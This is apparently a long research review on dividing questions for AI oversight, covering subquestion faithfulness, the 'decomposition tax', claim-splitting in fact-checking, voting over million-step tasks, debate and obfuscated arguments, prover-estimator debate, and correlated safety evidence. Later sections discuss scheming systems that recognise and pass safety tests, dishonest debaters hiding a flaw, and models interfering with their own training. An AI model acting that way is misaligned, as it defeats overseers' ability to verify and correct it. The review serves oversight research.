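| Questions | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions in one context | Each subquestion isolated |
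|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Questions with unstated steps (StrategyQA) | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Dividing the questions lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, and isolating the subquestions lowered it by another 3.8. With isolated subquestions, the model still beat the 79.7% it scored when it saw worked examples but answered without reasoning first.

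Some of the loss came from badly written subquestions. The model sometimes wrote one that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then repeated it instead of rewording it.

### What isolation gained

The researchers accepted some loss of accuracy because they wanted the written reasoning to be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. They couldn't observe this directly, so they altered the reasoning or the question and checked whether the answer changed.

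In one test, researchers cut off the model's reasoning partway and asked for an answer. A model that gives the same answer without most of its reasoning probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. The score, which is higher when the model relies more on its reasoning, was 10.8 for ordinary reasoning, 11.7 for subquestions answered in one context, and 20.5 for subquestions answered in isolation.

In another test, researchers inserted a mistake into one step of the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. The final answer changed for 9.6% of questions with ordinary reasoning, 28.7% when the model answered subquestions in one context, and 33.6% when it answered each subquestion in isolation.

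The researchers also added a hint, in which the user said she thought a particular wrong option was correct. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary reasoning, 29.1 with subquestions answered in one context, and only 9.2 with subquestions answered in isolation. The researchers never saw the model mention the hint in its reasoning. These figures imply that accuracy with the hint was about 73% for isolated subquestions and 65% for ordinary reasoning, whereas ordinary reasoning was more accurate without it. The protection came from isolating the subquestions, since dividing the question within a single context made the model easier to sway. A second kind of hint, in which the right answer to every worked example was option A, made little difference to any of the three methods.

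The test with inserted mistakes can also be read as evidence against isolation. A model that relies on its written steps is easier to correct because someone can find the bad step, but an undetected mistake is also more likely to make its answer wrong. The tests also covered only one model, which is now very old.

### The same steps, with and without the question

Moving each subquestion to its own context changes both what the model sees and how many times researchers call it. In *The Decomposition Tax*, a September 2026 preprint, Bu, Peng and colleagues changed only what the model sees.

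Bu and colleagues wrote fixed chains of steps for solving mathematics problems. The main chain has four steps. The first lists the quantities in the problem and what the problem asks for, a later step writes the arithmetic expressions, and the last gives the answer. In the strict version, each step after the first receives only the previous step's message. In the re-grounded version, each step also receives the original problem. Both versions use the same instructions and limit on output length, and they call the difference in accuracy between the two the decomposition tax.

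They tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from nine organisations. The models have between 1 and 24 billion parameters, so all of them are small. Each test used 200 problems, either from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with awkward numbers, or from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved by the model with the largest loss, Google's gemma-3-12B, and by the three newest models. (The re-grounded figures for the newest three are the strict score plus the published difference.)

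| Model | Strict chain | Re-grounded chain | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 79.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |

Hiding the problem lowered gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 40.5 points, and dividing it lowered accuracy by another 24. With the newest models, dividing alone lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 5.5 points, and most of the loss came from hiding the problem. The main chain's loss of accuracy was statistically clear in 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard. Where a single call beat a strict chain by more than five points, re-grounding typically recovered 63% of the gap.

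Even with re-grounding, the main chain beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Dividing the work also hurt the strongest model that Yu and colleagues tested on household chores, even though it had everything in view. It completed 90.3% of the chores without a list of subtasks and 70.9% with one. In both experiments, the models could often do the whole task without dividing it. These losses are a good reason not to divide such tasks, but we can infer little from them about tasks that are too hard for a model.

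A re-grounded step gives the model more text than a strict one, and any extra text might help. To check this, Bu and colleagues gave three models the GSM-Hard problems again with all but at most one word blanked out. This placebo added at least 60% as much text as real re-grounding, and accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points. They ran no placebo on MATH-500, and they didn't test whether a strict chain could use the extra computation in another way, such as a second attempt.

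Showing half the words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three quarters recovered 15% to 40% of it. This is plausible because a problem missing one essential phrase is often as unsolvable as one missing ten.

### What the message leaves out

Suppose the problem is "Anna has 12 marbles, which is twice as many as Ben. How many do they have together?" The first step lists the quantities, 12 and 2, and notes that the problem asks for the total. A model that sees only this list can't determine whether Ben has 6 marbles or 24, so it has to guess between totals of 18 and 36. The list is accurate but not sufficient in the statistical sense, because it omits how the quantities are related.

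Bu and colleagues prevented much of the loss by adding a clause requesting "every relationship stated between them" to the instructions for the step that writes the list. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the clause cut the loss in a three-step chain from 36.5 points to 7.0. Having this model write prose instead of a list also reduced the loss, to 11.5 points without the clause and 4.5 with it. With lists, the clause reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

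The choice between re-grounding and better messages could matter for low-bandwidth oversight. Re-grounding shows every worker the original question, including anything misleading in it, so it gives up some of the protection of a narrow view. A better message can recover accuracy without showing anyone the original, but the designer has to know what kind of information matters. That is easier for arithmetic than for a novel with a lying narrator.

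The size of the loss also depends on how well the instructions suit the problems. When Bu and colleagues removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-step chain's instructions, the loss on MATH-500 shrank by 11.5 to 35 points in all seven models that had lost accuracy. The same change didn't remove the loss in a four-step chain. On a task with no mathematics, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons they could make, for example 7.5 points instead of 27. So a loss of 40 points is an extreme case, and accuracy may fall much less on other kinds of work.

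### Where to show the question again

Bu and colleagues tested which step should receive the original problem again when only one can. In their chain, the first message restated the problem in full and the second left things out. Giving the problem again to the step after the incomplete message worked better than giving it to the step before that message, even though everything later depends on the earlier step. This held in all seven models and on both sets of problems.

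With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every step in the original problem raised accuracy by 25 points. Re-grounding only the step after the information was lost raised it by 23.5 points, while re-grounding only the step before lowered it by 2.5. Re-grounding only the earlier step slightly lowered accuracy for all seven models on MATH-500 and lowered it for three on GSM-Hard. The earlier step already had a full restatement of the problem, so the original added little new information, and its instructions still told it to pass on an incomplete list.

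Re-grounding is cheap when the question is a few sentences long. With a long document, the extra reading can itself cause mistakes. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a way to separate this cost from the cost of missing information. Write G for the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that a higher G means a worse result. The handoff tax is then

h = G(from the summary) − G(from the full material) + extra loss caused by length

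Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time from a summary and 90% from the full material, but would succeed 95% of the time if the full material's length did no harm. In natural logarithms, the observed difference between the summary and the full material is ln(0.90/0.80), or about 0.12, and the harm from length is ln(0.95/0.90), or about 0.05. The loss from missing information is the sum of the two, about 0.17. Comparing only the 80% and 90% rates would underestimate this loss.

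### Predictions that failed

Bu and colleagues recorded dated predictions before scoring them, and several failed. The most important failure was a rule that a step would lose accuracy if it had to turn the message straight into an expression, but not if it could reason through the problem again. They tested this rule on two new chains against a simpler one based only on the message. Of the four predictions on which the rules disagreed, the simpler rule was right on three, and the fourth couldn't be scored. In one of the new chains, re-grounding raised gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 9 points at the step that couldn't reason afresh and by 46 points at the step that could.

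They also expected half of a problem to recover at least 30% of the loss, but it didn't in any of the three models. On GSM-Hard, they expected what a message contains to matter at least twice as much as whether it is a list or prose, but this held for at most one model in four. They expected the causes of the loss to be the same in newer models, but on MATH-500 both tests of this failed. For gemma-4-12B, the wording of the message hardly mattered, and the loss depended mostly on whether the next step could reason afresh.

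The project originally aimed to test a program that chooses which steps to re-ground. A month after the experiments ended, Bu and colleagues withdrew the seven predictions tied to that aim without formally scoring them. Their data contradict five of the seven. One of those five was that chains with full messages would lose no accuracy, but one model lost 34 points in such a chain. The team later made the decomposition tax its subject.

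The main result is too large and widespread to be due to chance, and 54 of 118 tests remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The advice to re-ground the step after the loss is also fairly well supported, because the prediction for the three newest models on MATH-500 was made before those models were run. Explanations of why one step loses more accuracy than another have much less support.

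The strict chain is also more restrictive than most proposals for decomposition. Each step loses the earlier messages as well as the problem, and no step can request missing information. A worker in one of Ought's workspaces who received "12, 2, total" could have someone check the original text to find out who has twice as many marbles.

### Checking claims in pieces

Many fact-checking programs check a text claim by claim, as Google DeepMind's did. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether splitting the text helps. The table compares checking each text whole with two ways of splitting it, one of which produces more pieces. It gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

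| Text | Checking model | Whole | Fewer pieces | More pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, split into 2.6 or 3.9 pieces | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| The same claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT's answers, split into 5.1 or 8.7 pieces | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| The same answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting a text tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. The table supports this only roughly, since the strongest checker, GPT-4o-mini, did slightly better on text split into fewer pieces than on the whole text. The clearest result is that splitting the text finely hurt whichever checker was better at judging the whole text.

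To find out why, the researchers read cases that the checker got right when it saw the whole text but wrong after the text was split. Some pieces left out a cause or contrast that connected two facts, much like the missing relationships in the mathematics problems. Others became vague, such as a claim from a text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft: "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military". This names neither the aircraft nor what the factor affects. Some splits repeated the same fact in several pieces, and some changed the meaning.

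Much of the accuracy loss came from splitting the answers badly rather than from splitting itself. When Hu and colleagues asked a model to look for splitting errors and rewrite the pieces, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the finely split answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its score on whole texts.

Other work on fact-checking also found that smaller pieces are not always better. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checkers performed below their best on the pieces existing methods produced, and trains a program to find a size that suits the checker. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped only when each piece came with its own matching evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence with every piece didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

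### Dividing only when one step isn't enough

Splitting a problem helps on some questions and hurts on others, so a system can try the simple method first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *Select-Then-Decompose*. On school arithmetic, reasoning in a single call scored 93.5%, while splitting the problem into separate calls that could run in parallel scored 90.8%. On a task that asks for a story containing the answers to five trivia questions, the same kind of splitting raised the score from 49.6% to 64.3%. Splitting suits that task because the trivia questions are unrelated.

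In their system, a model first chooses a method that seems to suit the question. It then rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1, and if the rating is below 0.7, the system tries another method, up to three times. For about 85% of questions, the final method needed only one model call. On programming problems and questions about linked facts, the system came close to the best accuracy of any method at about a quarter of the average cost.

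Without the check, accuracy on the programming problems fell from 88.6% to 86.0%. But the system divides a question further only when the model doubts its answer, so it doesn't do this when the model is confident but wrong. An overseer would need another signal for cases like the tutor with the malicious link, where GPT-5-mini was confident about its answers on weeds and cats.

Chen and colleagues varied the division more directly in their spreadsheet experiment by adding a manager, a model that splits the user's instruction into subtasks, to a system that ran on GPT-5-mini. The share of tasks completed correctly rose by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. With the manager, the system completed six more of the 97 tasks that involved formulas, which take many small operations, but three fewer of the 39 that involved pivot tables, which it could already create with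 one command. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that division is useful only for what a system can't do in one step.

The manager had a clearer effect on how the system failed. The share of tasks that ended in a plausible but wrong spreadsheet, with no warning, fell from 33% to 25%. Most of the difference became failures that the system could report. This helps an overseer even if accuracy stays the same, because she can use a reported failure to decide where to look.

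Chen and colleagues also added a model that checked each step. It rejected 76% of steps when asked whether the spreadsheet now satisfied the whole subtask, mostly because later steps were still to come, but 4% when asked only whether the step had achieved its own purpose. So a checker who sees the larger goal still needs a question specific to the step being checked.

### Frontier models

No published experiment appears to have repeated Bu and colleagues' comparison on the most capable models of 2026. The nearest results come from agents that hand work to other agents, a setup more like Ought's relay than a tree of isolated subquestions.

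*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares a chain of eight agents, each taking over from the last, with one agent that keeps its memory through eight attempts. Both can earn up to five marks in each of 56 test worlds. In the second half of the series, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 marks as a chain and 4.57 with its own memory. The much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 1.94 and 2.52. With handovers, Astra lost 19% of the gain it had made with memory, and Luna lost 48%. By the end, Astra's chain performed about as well as a single agent had after about four attempts, so half of the experience was in effect wasted.

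A handover can also fail because one word is left out. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), one model coordinates while another writes the code to build an AI agent. In 29 of 292 builds, the coordinator had the name of a required data field but never passed it on. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each left it out in 4 of 18 builds, while the stronger Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Most cases were in compliance review tasks, where builds with a missing name averaged 0.18 and the rest averaged 0.44.

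Stronger models therefore seem to write better messages, but Yu and colleagues found that they can also lose more accuracy when they receive a short one. It isn't clear which effect would be larger in a chain of frontier models. A test like Bu and colleagues' would take only about 1,600 calls for a four-step chain and 200 problems. It would need harder problems than those in MATH-500, since gemma-4-12B solves 86.5% of those in a single call.

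## Can an answer assembled from many judgements be trusted?

If an answer depends on 100 steps all being right, and mistakes are independent, 99% reliability per step gives a right answer only 36.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 90.5%. Checking a few steps would hardly reveal the difference between one mistake in 100 and one in 1,000, even though that difference determines whether the whole answer is usually right.

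A simple way to make each step more reliable is to have three people judge it and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens about three times in 10,000 if each is right 99% of the time and they make mistakes independently. All 100 steps are then right about 97% of the time. But if whatever misleads one judge also misleads the other two, the majority is no more reliable than a single judge. The table shows the results when the judges make some of their mistakes together and the rest independently.

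| Share of mistakes that all judges make together | All 100 steps right with three judges | Upper limit with any number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 100% |
| A tenth | 88.3% | 90.5% |
| Half | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| All | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Adding judges can't remove the mistakes they share, and language models seem to share a lot of them, as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did on the spreadsheet tasks.

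Mistakes that cluster across steps have the opposite effect. If a judge gets every step wrong on one day in 100 and makes no mistakes on the other days, she gets all 100 steps right 99% of the time. So how far to trust the whole answer depends on which mistakes occur together as well as how often judges are wrong.

### A million steps without a mistake

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to make every move correctly. When leading models of that year wrote out the whole solution in one go, they rarely succeeded with more than six disks, which take 63 moves.

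Each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model replied with its move and the new position, which a program passed to the next call.

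The program asked for at least three answers to every step and continued until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, a required lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and a lead of three, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a million steps, so the chance of finishing this puzzle without a mistake would be only 34%. A lead of four would raise it to 99%. GPT-4.1-mini made only about one mistake per 1,000 steps, at least in its shorter answers, so a lead of three was enough. Without voting, it would have made about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. At the same error rate, a puzzle 1,000 times as long would need a lead of only four votes, so length is not much of an obstacle.

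Voting is affordable because the steps are small. Two copies of a model that each write out 1,000 moves will rarely agree on all of them. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that a model that gets 99% of single moves right would cost roughly 17,000 times as much to run if each call had to produce 1,000 moves instead of one. This is a reason to divide a task finely even if one person or model could take in all of it.

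Even here, some mistakes weren't independent. If they had been, the first two answers would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. The number was much higher until the researchers discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which were often signs that the model was confused. On one step, the vote went to 18 rounds. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the model kept mistaking the first disk listed for the top one, so it tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which lay under ten others. The right answer eventually won, perhaps partly because the wrong ones disagreed about the resulting position and split their votes.

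The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a strategy they knew was correct, so the model didn't have to work out how to divide the problem. The position contains everything needed for the next step. Each step also has exactly one right answer, so a program can count identical votes and the researchers can measure the error rate before they start. The model is also far more likely to be right than wrong. If it were right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agreed, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce its accuracy to 23%.

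Meyerson and colleagues say they tested how well models carry out a plan, not whether they can come up with one. In a preliminary experiment, the models also had to choose how to break down the multiplication of two five-digit or six-digit numbers. With enough votes, they got all of the five-digit products right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is encouraging, but schoolchildren learn a correct way to break down multiplication. An overseer who has to judge a new scientific argument usually has no such method and may not be able to tell whether a step is right.

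### A mistake that nobody can find

Debate seems to let a judge avoid checking every step. In the example about prime numbers, the judge had to check only one number. This works only if the honest player can tell, at every stage, which part of the other player's claim is wrong.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debates between people on physics problems. They chose judges who could reason critically but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. Early on, dishonest players won by being vague or by changing their account of what they had meant, and new rules largely fixed this. However, the researchers found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both players know contain a mistake neither can find.

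Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The honest player can show that it isn't prime with a fast test that doesn't reveal any factors. The dishonest player argues that it is prime because it has no factor below a certain size and none above it. One of these two claims about factors must be false. If the honest player could always tell which, she could find the factors by repeating the question with different sizes, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

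The same trick works in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest player picks a statement A that is as likely as not to be true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, and someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The player can then defend each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims and still only one mistake. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

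In a real debate, A must also be relevant and sound like something an honest player would say. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. They didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the mistakes.

A judge can't reject every long argument that nobody can fully check, because honest arguments can be long too. A dishonest player can claim that a correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step she checks looks fine, with one player who trusts it and another who doesn't. The honest player may know from experience that the opponent's approach is a bad one, but this is hard to prove to an outsider. The honest player might be able to prove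 it for RSA-2048, because factoring is known to be hard, so Barnes and Christiano didn't expect that example to cause trouble in practice.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument has to be either short enough that most of it can be checked or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. This was a serious setback, because they had hoped that debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to write out. When the players have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what the players could have written out and checked in full.

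As one commenter suggested, writing out the whole argument works when it is short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an argument that is short for an AI system can become impractically long when broken into steps that a person can judge. Amplification doesn't avoid this problem. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, a tree of subquestions may include some that the model can't answer, and people can't always distinguish such a tree from one that leads to the right answer unless they unpack all of it.

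### Betting on the parts

In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues' *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the player who doubts an argument no longer has to find the mistake. She only has to say how likely each part is to be true. In outline, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the claim is to be true.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims.
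3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a human judge can answer directly.

In each round, Alice earns points if Bob's earlier probability for a claim doesn't fit his new probabilities for its parts and she has correctly said whether the earlier one was too high or too low. Bob loses as many points as she gains. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities.

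Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time, but the tenth time she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and she could do better only if she knew which subclaim is false.

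This also shows why Bob has to say how the subclaims depend on each other. He knows that one of the ten is false, so he can assign zero probability to all ten being true, which fits his view that the original claim is false. If he treated them as independent, his figures would imply a 35% chance that all ten were true, and Alice could profit from the mismatch even though her argument was wrong. Barnes and Christiano had met the same problem with two claims. An honest player who gives each claim a 50% chance seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true, even if she is sure that one of them is false. Their solution was to ask for the probability of the second claim assuming that the first is true.

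Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from systematically profiting from errors in his probabilities without needing much more computing power than she has, provided that each round has only a few subclaims. The proof starts with a Bob who knows nothing and corrects his probabilities whenever Alice could profit this way. After a limited number of corrections, she no longer can. But the corrections use the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The proof therefore shows that a good enough Bob exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds him.

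### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

An honest Alice faces a different danger. Suppose she has a correct proof that needs all of its 100 lemmas. Bob can claim that exactly one lemma is false, so the proof fails, and that each lemma has a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the proof but only one percentage point off on each lemma, so Alice has very little to win by challenging him.

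The protocol therefore needs arguments to be stable, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then for some number ρ,

probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρε

This must hold however the mistakes are correlated. For the proof, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each lemma can mean that the conclusion is certain to be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies find the drug effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A 1% doubt about each study then leaves at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

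Training also takes fewer debates when ρ is low. In an ordinary recursive debate with four rounds and ten subclaims per round, an opponent who picks subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw about once in 10,000 debates. With prover-estimator debate and a ρ of 4, developers would get a useful training signal after about 256 debates.

If an argument isn't stable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one can't gain on average. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting true claims, as Ought's strictest rule did with the film reviews. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many important truths have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs generally aren't stable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those in Lean and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

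The guarantee also requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim in her own argument, which rules out an expert who is confident of a conclusion but can't justify the steps. The human judge's answers in the last round have to be correct too. The guarantee is about average rewards over many questions, so the answer to a particular question could still be wrong. The number of combinations Bob has to consider doubles with every subclaim, from 1,024 for 10 subclaims to over a million for 20.

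The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who have since joined the project found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition above.

Barnes was impressed by the formal work in Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but she wrote in the discussion that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide questions repeatedly. Her view seems fair for arguments that are correct but fragile, since the protocol rejects them along with the obfuscated ones. The result is more useful than her comment suggests for a developer whose main fear is accepting a false claim, if training can produce a good enough Bob.

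### Ten papers with one assumption

Bob's probabilities are useful only if somebody can judge the parts and knows how they depend on one another. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that people can do either for one of the most important uses of oversight. They consider a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research into whether the next, more capable system is safe. The research produces an overall estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

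Their first objection is that dividing the research doesn't remove the difficult judgements. One subquestion might be how much we can learn about the new system from an experiment on a small model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts could read everything relevant and still disagree. A wrong answer would undermine any estimate that relies on the experiment, and asking more experts wouldn't help much if they share a bias. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing the question is still worthwhile if people judge the parts better than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether people do.

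The other objection is that the answers may be hard to combine, even if each one is correct. Most methods of dividing questions assume that combining the answers is easy, for example because a conclusion follows whenever all its premises are true. In safety research, the answers are probabilities, and they may be correlated because the studies share methods, copies of one model carried out the studies, or the reviewers have the same biases.

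A second test helps much less if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and that every safe system passes a certain test, but so do a fifth of the unsafe ones. Of the 840 systems that pass, 40 are unsafe, or 4.8%. Those 840 then take a second, equally good test. If the two tests are independent, only eight unsafe systems pass both, and the share falls to 1.0%. But suppose both tests rely on the system not realising that it is being tested. An unsafe system that recognised the first test will probably recognise the second. If 80% of the 40 unsafe systems do, 32 pass both tests, making up 3.8% of the systems that remain. Someone who treated the tests as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly four.

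The error from wrongly assuming that tests are independent grows with the number of tests. After ten independent tests of this kind, about one in 39 million of the systems that passed them all would be unsafe. If all ten tests have exactly the same weakness, the figure is still 4.8%, or about one in 21. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that all provide evidence that a system is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

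*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* applies this point to debate. If all the evidence has the same blind spot, checking any single piece reveals nothing unusual, and adding more never makes the conclusion more reliable. The post criticises a proof that needed the pieces of evidence to be independent in a certain sense. The 2026 definition of stability doesn't need this independence because it allows for mistakes that occur together, but ten tests with the same blind spot are still no more informative than one.

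Checking studies in pairs can miss dependencies among three or more. If you toss two fair coins and record each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

In many sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium, and gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get the chance to correct such mistakes in time, because an overly optimistic estimate could lead them to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI-written research to contain mistakes that are especially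 hard to see, since training on human approval removes mainly the mistakes that people notice.

Prover-estimator debate partly answers the objection about recombination, because Bob's estimates can reflect that ten papers are likely to be right or wrong together. (Irving helped to write both papers.) But Bob has to learn this in training, which ultimately depends on human verdicts. If the people who give them also overlook the shared assumption, the rewards won't correct him. The number of combinations also limits how many papers he can consider at once. Forty papers can be right or wrong in about a trillion combinations, so somebody would first have to sort them into small groups, and a poor grouping could separate papers that depend on each other.

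Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to show how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think these could help. But such a diagram can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed, and people who see only part of the evidence are less likely to notice them. Someone who reads one paper can't know that nine others make the same assumption, and neither can someone who receives only ten probabilities. The person who combines the answers therefore needs at least to ask what assumptions each one depends on, and to see the replies together.

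Another suggestion is to reduce the amount of evidence people have to read. An AI system would produce a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research had found, and developers would score these studies by how well another system could predict the original conclusions from them. People could then read all of the new studies. But if the original papers share a false assumption, new studies with a perfect score will probably share it.
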